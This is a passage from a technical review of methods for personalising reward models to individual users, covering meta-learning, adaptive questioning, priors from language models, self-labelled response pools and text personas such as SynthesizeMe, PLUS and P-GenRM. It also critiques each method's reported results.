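In the main experiments, γ = 0.5 and the threshold τ is set so that half the users in each batch have losses above it. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. A high loss can come from unusual tastes or inconsistent answers, and the multiplier is the same in either case.

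For a new user, the model repeats only the inner update, using all of that user's comparisons. On Reddit TLDR this was 50 comparisons, far more than most real users would provide before using an assistant.

Cai and colleagues report that their method is 65.3% accurate on PRISM, compared with 64.4% for a shared model. On Reddit TLDR, with 100 comparisons from each training user, the figures are 69.6% and 67.8%. All of these figures average over training users and new users. However, the method used embeddings from the second version of Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model, while most of the baselines, apparently including the shared model, used the first. The second version is more accurate even without personalisation, by 0.8 points on PRISM and 1.8 on Reddit TLDR. The paper also reports the method's accuracy with the older embeddings.

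| Dataset | Shared model, older embeddings | Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 64.4% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 comparisons | 67.8% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 comparisons | 68.1% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

On equal terms, the gains are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 points. They are small but appear in all three rows, and each row is an average over 20 random splits of the users. For new users alone, the gain on PRISM is 0.7 points, from 64.2% to 64.9%.

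The learned starting point matters most. Fitting each user's weights separately instead lowered accuracy for new PRISM users to 63.1%, below that of the shared model. Replacing the two features with a single network lowered accuracy to 63.8%, and removing the extra weight for hard users lowered it to 64.5%.

Accuracy rose slightly with a second feature but did not rise further with more. Multiplying both of a user's weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged, so the two-feature model effectively has one adjustable number per user. Either these users differ in little else that the embeddings capture, or they made too few comparisons to show other differences.

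It is unclear how much of the method's gain comes from adapting to each user, because the inner step is small. Cai and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser whose first step changes each parameter by about the learning rate, which was 0.001 on PRISM. Unless the starting weights were also tiny, this change would hardly affect any ranking. It would amount to very strong shrinkage towards the starting weights, which would explain why the method beats separately fitted weights, but much of its advantage over the shared model could then come from better shared features. However, accuracy for new users rose as they supplied more comparisons, which suggests adaptation contributes. None of the three ablations scores new users with the unadapted starting weights, which would show how much adaptation adds.

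### The users whom models predict worst

For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, Meta Reward Modeling was right only 37.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This is partly because the researchers selected these users by the model's accuracy for them on the test itself. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each user had ten independent test comparisons, the tenth with the lowest scores would still average about 37%, or about 43% with fifteen comparisons each. So the result does not show that the model consistently misjudges these people. Giving extra weight to hard users raised the 37.9% figure by only 0.7 percentage points, about the size of the variation between random divisions of the users.

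Predictions are likely to be poor for people with unusual tastes. In the shrinkage example with five comparisons, the expected squared error is 0.19 for a user one standard deviation from the average and 0.63 for a user two standard deviations away. Shrinkage is still more accurate for the more unusual user than the population average, which would give that user an error of 1.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of ratings and other labels. The algorithms use an annotator's earlier labels, and other people's, to predict how that annotator will label a text. The squared error rose by 2.5% of the scale's squared range, or 250 on a scale from 0 to 100, for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with others. No single family of algorithms accounted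 for the result.

The number of labels a person had supplied made no significant difference, although the shrinkage formula implies that more data should help. This is only weak evidence that extra feedback doesn't help, because the study compares different people, and those who label more texts may differ in other ways. Cai and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from the same new users, and every method they tried was more accurate with more comparisons.

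## Choosing better questions and using information other than comparisons

A new user will answer only a few questions, so it matters which ones the developer asks. Suppose each user is one of two equally likely types. If both types always choose response A, the question is useless because the developer already knows the answer. If type 1 chooses A with probability 0.9 and type 2 with probability 0.1, an answer of A raises the probability that the user is type 1 from 50% to 90%.

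Information gain puts a number on this. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about the user's type z once the developer has seen the answer v:

$$I(v;z) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_v\big[H(z \mid v)\big], \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Before the question the uncertainty is 1 bit. After either answer the two types have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. Other questions are worth less:

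| Type 1 chooses A | Type 2 chooses A | Uncertainty about the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| 90% | 50% | 0.88 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 bits | 0.53 bits |

A common shortcut, uncertainty sampling, is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. The second row shows how this can fail. If both types choose at random, the answer is as unpredictable as possible but gives no information about the user.

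The best question also depends on earlier answers. Once a user has answered A, a second question of the same kind would add only 0.21 bits, because the developer is already fairly sure of the user's type. If users also differ in an unrelated taste that the developer has not asked about, a question about that taste could still add 0.53 bits.

### How much adaptive questions add

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system called CAPE, which asks users directly how much they want a particular quality, such as humour or formal definitions, instead of showing them two responses. CAPE uses earlier users' complete preference profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together, so one answer also changes its estimates for qualities it never asks about. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, it may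 ask about formal definitions next.

The test used simulated users who typically cared about two to four of the available qualities and answered five questions each. GPT-4.1 wrote a response based on CAPE's predictions and judged how well it suited the user. On a scale where a generic response scores 0% and one based on the user's complete profile scores 100%, CAPE scored 77–87% across four sets of problems. But using the average profile of earlier users, without asking any questions, scored 72–82%, so the five questions added only 4 to 6 points. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions did worse than the average profile on three of the four sets. On the mathematics problems, it asked every user the same questions.

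Most of CAPE's improvement came from the learned links between preferences. Five random questions closed 21% of the gap between the average profile and the complete one, and five adaptive questions closed 24%. Choosing questions adaptively therefore saved about one question per user. For each set of problems, Bose and colleagues used either information gain or uncertainty sampling, whichever did better on validation data, so the experiment does not show that information gain beats uncertainty sampling.

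### How PReF chooses comparisons

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which chooses the pairs of responses that a user compares. Like LoRe, PReF represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared features, but it allows negative weights. For a new user, it searches for the pair whose score gap is most uncertain given the user's answers so far.

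Let d be the difference between the features of two candidate responses, and let $d_s$ be the same difference for a question s that the user has already answered. PReF picks the pair that maximises

$$\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}, \qquad H = \beta I + \sum_s \sigma'(\hat w^\top d_s)\, d_s d_s^\top$$

where $\hat w$ is the current estimate of the user's weights and β sets how strongly PReF pulls those weights towards zero. The matrix H keeps track of how much the answers have revealed about each combination of features. The slope of the logistic function, σ′, is 0.25 when the model expects the user to be indifferent and about 0.05 when it predicts a score gap of 3. Answers that the model could already predict therefore count for little.

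For example, suppose the features are brevity and formality, β is 0.5, and the user has answered four questions in which the responses differed by one unit of brevity. If the model gave each response a 50% chance of being chosen, H has an entry of 4 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for formality. Another pair that differs by one unit of brevity scores √(1/1.5) = 0.82, while a pair that differs by one unit of formality scores √(1/0.5) = 1.41. PReF therefore selects the formality pair next.

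Unlike information gain, this rule does not account for how predictable the next answer is. If a user clearly prefers formal responses but the strength of that preference is unknown, PReF may keep selecting questions about formality even though the user's answers are predictable.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF can estimate a user's weights from 10 to 20 questions. In one test, 15 questions chosen by PReF worked as well as more than 40 random ones, a much larger reduction than CAPE's. This may be because CAPE had only 15 qualities to ask about, whereas PReF could choose from many pairs of responses.

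Most of the evidence for PReF comes from simulated users. In one dataset, GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two traits from seven opposed pairs, such as verbose or concise. PReF needed only five answers from a new user to predict choices better than a shared reward model. With 5, 10 and 20 answers it scored 77%, 83% and 85%, while VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%, so PReF did better than VPL only with 10 or 20 answers. (The paper's text describes these scores as a measure of how well the reward predicts choices, but the table's caption calls them win rates.) In Lee and colleagues' later test on PersonalLLM, however, PReF did worse than a shared model for new users.

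### PReF's human study

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts, each with two responses, and chose one response or neither. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons and used the answers to fit the volunteer's weights. The other 15 used randomly chosen prompts, and one response came from GPT-4o while the other was a personalised version of it. The volunteers did not know the task had two parts.

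To personalise a response, the researchers had a language model revise GPT-4o's original in many randomly chosen styles, then used the volunteer's fitted reward to pick one of the revisions. The personalised responses had a win rate of 67% (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some volunteers preferred them almost every time and others were close to indifferent, but the paper's breakdown by person covers only 25 participants.

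This is unusually direct evidence, since real people judged the responses that a personal reward had selected for them. But the study had no control in which volunteers saw a revision chosen at random or for the average user, so some of the 67% could come from revision itself, or from styles that nearly everyone in this group liked. The baseline also differed slightly from GPT-4o's default, because the researchers had told it to write a single short paragraph.

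A developer can also ask all the questions about a single prompt. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a system that generates a pool of responses to the user's prompt, asks the user to compare pairs from the pool, and returns one response when a stopping rule is met. This suits a long or important task, but the answers may reveal little about what the user wants in response to other prompts.

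### Starting from a prior

Before a user answers any questions, predictions depend entirely on the prior, the range of preferences the model assumes a new user might have. Shrinkage takes its prior from earlier users, but a new kind of task has no earlier users.

In *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026), a language model proposes the prior. The model receives a description of the task and, optionally, of the user, and estimates trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. A formula converts these trade-offs into weights. If the traveller would pay 30 francs to save an hour, or half a franc a minute, an extra minute counts half as much against an option as an extra franc. The prior is a normal distribution centred on these weights, and Bayes' rule updates it after each choice the user makes.

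The language model's uncertainty ranges were much too narrow. They had to be about 16 times wider before the model learned from choices as quickly as it did with a fixed variance, so Arcanjo and colleagues used the fixed variance.

The tests used seven datasets, mostly from surveys, with 100 test users in each. The table shows accuracy before the model has seen any of the user's choices. The uninformed prior centres every weight on zero. The prior in the last column was fitted to the choices and characteristics of 284 to 1,204 other people.

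| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, task and user | Prior fitted to other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| Trips in London | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
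| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

With information about the user, the language model's prior beat the uninformed one by 5 to 40 points. The two largest gains somewhat overstate the improvement, because on the travel datasets the uninformed prior scored below the 35% and 25% expected from guessing. On four of the seven datasets, the language model did better without any information about the user. Most of its contribution therefore came from general knowledge about the task.

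The advantage was also short-lived. On three datasets, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice. Arcanjo and colleagues also estimated how many people a developer would have to survey to do as well as the language model's prior. The answer was roughly 6 to 40 people when they judged the prior by the probabilities it gave to users' choices, but about six at most when they judged it by accuracy, except on the beer dataset.

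These results are only indirect evidence about responses from a language model. A response's warmth or depth has no natural unit, unlike the price and duration of a train journey. Learned reward features are harder still, because they have no fixed meaning that a language model could weight. The credit-card dataset is the closest match. Its attributes had been disguised, so the language model rated how desirable each one was from −100 to 100. A developer could collect similar ratings for named principles such as brevity.

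Developers seldom start without data when the task is judging text, though. A shared reward model usually reflects the judgements of far more than 40 people, so it is probably a better starting point than a language model's guesses. A prior based on those guesses would be most useful for a specialised task on which nobody has yet compared responses.

### Labelling a shared pool of responses

*PerSPL* trains on a user's real comparisons and on its own estimates of how that user would judge a shared pool of unlabelled responses. Most of these responses are the only ones to their prompts, so the method must predict from a response's score alone whether the user would like it.

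Ordinary reward-model scores are unsuitable for labelling individual responses as good or bad, because they may not be comparable across prompts. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 would label both responses to the first prompt as good and both responses to the second as bad. Subtracting each pair's average score turns both pairs into (0.5, −0.5), so a threshold of 0 labels all four responses correctly.

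A single response has no pair whose average the method could subtract. *PerSPL* therefore trains the model to produce centred scores in the first place, by adding a penalty to the usual loss for each labelled pair:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{r^+ + r^-}{2}\right)^2$$

Without λ, which is 0.01 in the main experiments, the penalty is about 10,100 for the first pair above and 0.25 for the second. It does not directly affect the gap between the two scores in a pair.

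For each user, the method next fits a curve that converts a score into the probability that the user would have chosen the response. The curve never falls as the score rises. On Reddit TLDR, a response with a probability above 0.8 gets a positive label, one below 0.2 gets a negative label, and the method ignores the rest. It then trains a new model on the real comparisons and these labels, and repeats the process.

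Centring assumes that the average quality of the two responses is about the same in every pair. If both responses to a prompt are poor, the chosen one still counts as a positive example.

The table gives accuracy for new users. The best rival is Meta Reward Modeling on Reddit TLDR and LoRe on Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset and comparisons per training user | Comparisons per new user | Best rival | PerSPL without the pool | PerSPL |
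|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TLDR, 100 | 50 | 69.8% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 | 50 | 69.6% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Chatbot Arena, 25 | 12 | 78.4% | Not reported | 81.0% |

On Reddit TLDR, the pool added 0.6 points in one setting and nothing in the other. Centring the pool was essential, because with 150 comparisons per training user, adding it uncentred lowered accuracy for new users from 69.6% to 62.5%.

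The gain on Chatbot Arena is larger, at 2.7 points over LoRe, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 4.3. The interval measures variation across five ways of dividing the same 38 unusually active users, so it does not show how much the gain might vary with other people. It is also unclear whether the pool produced the gain, because *PerSPL* reports no results without the pool on this dataset.

The pool helped more when labels were noisy. In a test on PersonalLLM's simulated users with 20% of the labels reversed, it raised accuracy for new users from 82.7% to 84.8%. But the benefit for new users disappeared when the pool's responses came from different language models than the labelled responses, with accuracy at 82.5%.

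### Using only what a user has written

Many people have never compared two responses for a developer but have written posts, reviews or questions. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* tests a small ranking model (2.8 million parameters) that uses such writing. A language model generates 64 candidate responses from the user's prompt and a profile drawn from their history. The ranking model then uses the language model's embeddings of the prompt, the profile and each candidate to predict how closely the candidate matches a reference text for that user, such as a headline they wrote.

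The measure of closeness is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If the user wrote "cheap flights to Rome" and the candidate is "cheap Rome flights", the longest shared sequence has two words. That is two-thirds of the candidate and half of the user's text. The harmonic mean of these shares gives a score of 0.57 out of 1, although the two texts mean nearly the same thing.

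On all nine datasets, the ranking model chose better candidates by this measure than four general reward models with seven or eight billion parameters. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.010 to 0.048. The ranking model had an advantage because it was trained on this measure, but it also did better on BLEU, a different measure of word overlap.

On the Amazon, Yelp and Google data, the researchers tested the ranking model against methods that need comparisons from each user. They created these comparisons by treating the candidate with the higher ROUGE-L as the user's choice. GPO scored about 0.005 higher than the ranking model on each dataset, while PReF and LoRe scored lower.

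No users judged the selected responses, and people may want to read something different from what they would write. Someone who posts terse reviews might still want detailed answers from an assistant.

The ranking model itself also seems to do little personalising. When the researchers replaced each user's profile or comparisons with another user's at the selection stage, the results changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including the ranking model. The paper attributes this to the candidates, which were already personalised because the language model was given the user's profile when it wrote them. The ranking model mostly helps by identifying candidates that resemble the reference texts, and it does this in nearly the same way for every user.

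## Describing a user's preferences in words

The methods described so far mostly represent a user as a list of numbers. A language model can instead write a description, such as "prefers detailed, balanced answers and dislikes unsupported opinions", and the reward model can take this text as an extra input:

$$z = \text{Summarise}(\mathcal{D}_u), \qquad r_u(x,y) = r(x,y,z)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_u$ is the user's past comparisons and z is the description. Any language model can use a description in words, whereas a list of numbers works only with the reward model trained with it. The user can also read the description and object to it.

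Words are less precise than numbers, since "prefers short answers" doesn't specify a length or how much detail the user would give up. A description can also be convincing but wrong. A language model asked to explain three choices will produce a plausible explanation even if the user picked at random, so the description needs some check.

### How SynthesizeMe guesses and checks

A user who chose a short answer with a source over a long answer without one may like brevity, sources or both. SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan and colleagues, has a language model guess the reasons for such choices and tests the guesses on the user's other choices. Their benchmark uses the first 50% of each user's comparisons for training, the next 20% for validation and the last 30% for the final test.

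1. **Guess reasons.** The language model sees the prompt and both responses from a training comparison, but not the user's choice. It speculates about what the user wants and predicts the choice. SynthesizeMe discards the reasoning if the prediction is wrong. It makes ten attempts on random subsets of the comparisons and keeps the set of reasoning that best helps the model to predict the validation choices.

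2. **Write a persona.** The language model turns the surviving reasoning into a short description of the user. Ryan and colleagues used an automatic search on PRISM users to find good instructions for this step, then kept the same instructions for everyone.

3. **Pick examples.** With the persona in its prompt, the model predicts the training choices again. After ten more attempts, SynthesizeMe keeps the past comparisons that best help to predict the validation choices.

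The final prompt contains the persona and the chosen examples. No part of the language model changes.

The check is weak when a user has made few choices. The median Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark has seven comparisons, which leaves one or two for validation. If ten attempts each guessed two validation choices at random, the chance of at least one getting both right would be 1 − (3/4)¹⁰ = 94%. With four validation comparisons, about the median for PRISM, the chance is still 48%. A description can also predict a choice correctly without giving the user's reason for it. "Likes brevity" and "likes sources" both predict the choice in the example above.

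Ryan and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt separately, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the judge.

| Information in the judge's prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None about the user | 56.69% | 54.35% |
| Running list of facts about the user | 57.57% | 54.20% |
| Persona | 53.70% | 53.84% |
| Examples | 61.97% | 57.76% |
| Persona and examples | 61.97% | 56.99% |

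The 95% intervals are about ±4 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.2 points on PRISM. All of the improvement came from the examples and none from the persona. Personas helped an eight-billion-parameter model more, using instructions optimised with the larger model. On Chatbot Arena, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 53.70% to 59.15% with a persona alone and to 61.62% with both a persona and examples.

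A shared reward model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same kind of data, did much better than any of these judges, scoring 68.31% on Chatbot Arena and 64.29% on PRISM. Fine-tuning it with SynthesizeMe's personas and examples changed these scores to 69.72% and 62.74%, differences well within the 95% intervals. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for language models used as judges without fine-tuning.

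Because the prompts are text, they can be used with different models. A prompt written by a small model could improve a larger model's predictions, and SynthesizeMe improved accuracy in 12 of 14 tests with Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. Most gains were between one and three points.

### Training the summary and the reward model together

SynthesizeMe selects among texts written by an unchanged language model, whereas PLUS trains the model that writes the text. Nam, Wan and colleagues introduced PLUS in *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries* (2025), and the conference version appeared as *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

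One language model, the summariser, receives a few of the user's past comparisons and writes a summary z of at most 50 or 100 words. The reward model uses this summary to score the two responses in a different comparison by the same user. The summariser's reward is the log-probability of the user's actual choice:

$$R(z) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big)$$

Suppose a user likes cats and the new comparison is between a statement about cats and one about dogs. The summary "prefers short, factual information" might lead to a score gap of 0.1 in favour of the cat statement, which gives a reward of −0.64. The summary "interested in cat behaviour" might lead to a gap of 2, which gives a reward of −0.13. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then makes the summariser more likely to write the second kind of summary. A penalty limits how far the summariser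 moves from its original behaviour.

The reward model trains on the same comparison by minimising −R(z), which is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with the summary as an extra input. As the summaries become more informative, the reward model learns to rely on them more, which gives the summariser a clearer signal about which details matter.

Nam and colleagues tested whether both models need training. Their simulated users each judged by a single criterion, like those in the VPL experiments. The trained models in the table have three billion parameters.

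| Summariser | Reward model | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Fixed | 42.20% | 53.50% |
| Fixed | Trained | 59.65% | 58.75% |
| GPT-4o, fixed | Trained | 59.30% | 60.80% |
| Trained | Trained | 69.85% | 62.45% |

With two types of user, training both the summariser and the reward model added about ten points, while using the much stronger GPT-4o as a fixed summariser added nothing. A reward model given each user's true criterion scored 68.95%, so the learned summaries apparently contained everything useful. With four types, the reward model given the true criterion scored 73.05%, well above PLUS, and PLUS beat GPT-4o's summaries by less than two points.

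PLUS also worked when the summariser received no comparisons, only past prompts and the responses the user had chosen. With a smaller reward model, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.3% for two types and rose from 61.8% to 62.45% for four. This matters because people talk to assistants far more often than they compare two responses. However, every response in this test was one the user preferred, which would not be true of an ordinary chat history.

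### PLUS's 25% improvement and 72% win rate

The paper's abstract reports that PLUS improves on the best personalised reward model by 25% for new users and topics, but does not specify which experiment produced this figure. The closest match is a test in which the training users preferred either cats or dogs and the new users preferred either birds or rabbits. PLUS scored 93.7% and VPL scored 44.8%. A reward model that received the past comparisons directly scored 72.5%, so PLUS's gain over it was 21 points, or 29% in relative terms.

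Summaries from an untrained language model already gave 85.8%, so most of that gain came from using summaries at all. The test shows that text can describe a preference that was not in the training data, but a preference between birds and rabbits is far simpler than most real ones.

GPT-4o answered prompts from 308 PRISM users who were not in the training data, once with a PLUS summary of the user and once without. The answers written with the summary won 72% of the time, or 69% when GPT-4.1 was used instead.

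Another reward model, not the users, judged these responses. It was given each user's importance ratings for attributes such as creativity and factuality. On the real choices of new PRISM users, this judge was only 62.3% accurate. If it were equally accurate on GPT-4o's responses, and its errors were unrelated to which response was personalised, the personalised response would win only 62.3% of the time even if every user preferred it. A 72% win rate therefore means that the judge was more accurate on these pairs or that its errors favoured the personalised responses. It might, for example, favour the detailed, balanced style that many of the summaries specify.

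The evidence from people's actual choices is weaker. Nam and colleagues measured accuracy on new conversations with PRISM users who were in the training data, and separately on users who were not.

| Information given to the reward model | Users in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| None (shared model) | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Summary from an untrained model | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| PLUS summary | 62.9% | 59.7% |
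| User's own attribute ratings | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS did best for users in the training data. For new users, it was 3.2 points behind the shared model, and training the summariser lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The two models may have fit the training users too closely. Nam and colleagues attribute the poor result to PRISM's small size relative to the variety of its users' preferences.

The same summaries were more useful to GPT-4o, which was not used in the training. They raised its accuracy in predicting new users' choices from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, scored 74.35% both with and without them, so it did better with no information about the user than GPT-4o did with the summaries.

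### How P-GenRM scores a response

SynthesizeMe and PLUS use the same description of a user for every prompt. P-GenRM writes a new persona and rubric for each prompt, so it could represent users whose preferences change with the situation.

The model receives the current prompt, three of the user's past comparisons and the candidate responses. It writes a persona suited to the situation, lists evaluation criteria and gives them weights that sum to 100. It then scores each response from 1 to 10 on every criterion and takes the weighted average. For the PRISM user who asked for music recommendations, helpfulness had a weight of 30. A response that scored 9 on helpfulness and 7 on every other criterion would receive 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.6.

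Training has three stages.

**Imitation.** The reasoning model o3 writes example evaluations using the user's past choices and any stated preferences or attribute ratings. Zhang and colleagues filter these evaluations and train a Llama model to reproduce the ones that remain.

**Reinforcement learning.** The model now has to write evaluations from past choices alone. For each comparison it writes several, and each one receives the reward

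$$R = 0.5 \times \text{process} + 1.0 \times \text{outcome}$$

The outcome reward is 1 if the response the user chose gets the higher score, and 0 otherwise. For the process reward, another language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the evaluation covers the user's stated preferences. If the user has stated none, a language model infers some from past choices, so the process reward measures agreement with another model's guess. An evaluation in the wrong format loses 0.1.

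The training algorithm, GRPO, makes evaluations with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose three evaluations earn 1.4 (correct, with coverage of 0.8), 1.1 (correct, with coverage of 0.2) and 0.4 (wrong, with coverage of 0.8). Their average is 0.97, so GRPO reinforces the first two. With these weights, a correct prediction always earns more than a wrong one, because coverage adds at most 0.5.

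**Harder examples.** The last stage continues the reinforcement learning with a growing share of comparisons in which the rejected response is hard to tell from the chosen one. It uses only the outcome reward, to give the model more freedom in handling these cases.

Zhang and colleagues measured how removing parts of this training affected the eight-billion-parameter model. The figures after ± are standard errors over five runs.

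| Training | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 72.68 ± 1.85% | 65.32 ± 0.56% |
| Without harder examples | 71.07 ± 1.44% | 63.82 ± 0.64% |
| Also without the process reward | 70.22 ± 1.74% | 62.70 ± 0.73% |
| Without harder examples or the outcome reward | 69.05 ± 1.59% | 60.94 ± 0.77% |
| Imitation only | 66.76 ± 1.42% | 57.08 ± 0.89% |
| None | 56.37 ± 2.16% | 52.04 ± 0.54% |

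Imitation brought the largest gain on Chatbot Arena, and reinforcement learning the largest on PRISM. The imitation gains look bigger than they are because they are measured against the untrained model in the last row, which had no information about the user. Showing that model the user's past choices, without training it, gave 58.53% on Chatbot Arena and 56.24% on PRISM. Imitating o3 therefore added less than a percentage point on PRISM over showing the model those choices.

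The process reward added 0.85 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.12 on PRISM, too little to distinguish from random variation between runs. But reinforcement learning with the process reward alone beat imitation by 2.3 and 3.9 points. Rewarding the model for covering a user's stated preferences evidently helped it predict the user's choices, even without a reward for predicting them.

### P-GenRM's lead over a shared model

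The next table gives results on PersonalRewardBench for models with eight billion parameters, without the extra sampling that P-GenRM can use when scoring.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 67.21 ± 2.07% | 63.27 ± 0.62% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 69.78 ± 1.98% | 62.84 ± 0.85% |
| P-GenRM | 72.68 ± 1.85% | 65.32 ± 0.56% |

If the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM leads the shared model by 5.5 points (standard error 2.8) and SynthesizeMe by 2.9 points (standard error 2.7). On PRISM, it leads the shared model by 2.1 points (standard error 0.8) and SynthesizeMe by 2.5 points (standard error 1.0). The PRISM leads are therefore probably not due to variation between runs, but the lead over SynthesizeMe on Chatbot Arena could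 easily be chance.

These standard errors may not fully reflect the small number of test comparisons. Ryan and colleagues' intervals for fine-tuned models, which account for it, are about ±5 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.7 on PRISM. Their shared model of the same size scored 64.29% on PRISM, which would cut P-GenRM's lead there to one point.

The 70-billion-parameter version of P-GenRM scored 2.3 points higher than the shared model on Chatbot Arena and 2.8 points higher on PRISM. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of personalisation, because P-GenRM also learned from o3's written reasoning and the shared model did not.

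P-GenRM needs three comparisons from each user to reach this accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of comparisons and tested them on Chatbot Arena.

| Comparisons from each user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.78 ± 2.66% |
| 2 | 64.62 ± 2.07% |
| 3 | 72.68 ± 1.85% |
| 4 | 72.50 ± 1.64% |

P-GenRM was 7.4 points behind the shared model with one comparison and 2.6 points behind with two. A developer would do better to use the shared model until a user has made three comparisons.

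Zhang and colleagues argue that three choices are the minimum needed to see a consistent pattern. That would explain some improvement, but an eight-point jump followed by no further gain is odd, since a fourth choice should also help to confirm a pattern. The size of the jump may be partly due to chance, or to training settings that suited three comparisons best. There is no equivalent test on PRISM.

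### Does the persona need to fit the situation?

To test whether situation-specific personas are better than fixed ones, Zhang and colleagues gave both kinds to language models that had no special training.

| Judge and dataset | No persona | Fixed persona (SynthesizeMe) | Situation-specific persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Chatbot Arena | 64.47% | 67.73 ± 1.94% | 69.14 ± 1.46% |
| o3, PRISM | 56.34% | 58.49 ± 1.22% | 63.87 ± 0.85% |
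| Qwen3-8B, Chatbot Arena | 61.82% | 62.57 ± 1.84% | 64.22 ± 1.58% |
| Qwen3-8B, PRISM | 55.01% | 56.33 ± 0.91% | 58.01 ± 0.83% |

The situation-specific persona was better in all four rows, but only the 5.4-point gap with o3 on PRISM was clearly larger than the variation between runs.

That gap probably has more than one cause. The published prompt for writing situation-specific personas includes the user's stated style requirements and attribute ratings, which PRISM participants supplied. SynthesizeMe uses only past choices. In the preliminary o3 test described earlier, adding this information to a persona raised accuracy by 2.15 points, so it could account for a good part of the gap. The gap was only 1.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where users supplied no such information. A fairer test would give both methods the same information and vary only whether the persona depends on the prompt.

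### Whether the text is faithful

A persona could improve predictions without describing the user correctly, for instance by prompting the judge to favour qualities that almost everyone likes. Ryan and colleagues compared SynthesizeMe's personas with the one or two sentences PRISM users had written about what they most wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini decided whether each persona and statement matched strongly.

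Personas written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a random user's statement 46–47% of the time. For the eight-billion-parameter model, that first figure fell to 50.2%. The personas therefore contained some information specific to the user, but most of the apparent agreement came from descriptions that would fit many people. When Ryan and colleagues grouped the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, the largest groups were about analytical depth and structured information, while humour was among the smallest.

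Even an accurate persona has no effect on the score unless the rubric reflects it. In the earlier P-GenRM example, the analysis for the moral question cites a rating of 30 out of 100 for "values", but the rubric gives it a weight of only 5. The weight need not equal the rating, but if the user rated helpfulness at about 80, as in a conversation about meditation, and helpfulness has a weight of 30, a proportional weight for "values" would be about 11.

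That difference can change which response wins. Suppose response A scores 9 on "values" and averages 6.7 on the other criteria, while response B scores 5 and averages 7. B wins by 6.90 to 6.82 if "values" has a weight of 5, but A wins by 6.95 to 6.78 if the weight is 11. A user who read the analysis would expect A to win, but the rubric gives B the higher score.

The example is also relatively easy, because its analysis draws on the user's stated wishes and attribute ratings. After the imitation stage, P-GenRM has to infer these from three past choices.

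The scores on each criterion may be unfaithful too. A model that favours one response can give it a 9 for helpfulness and the other a 6, so that the scores appear to justify its preference. P-GenRM's training does little to prevent this. The outcome reward depends only on which response gets the higher score, and the process reward depends on whether the evaluation covers the user's preferences. Neither directly penalises a weight that contradicts the persona or a score that contradicts the response, and the last training stage drops the process reward.

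### Letting users correct the description

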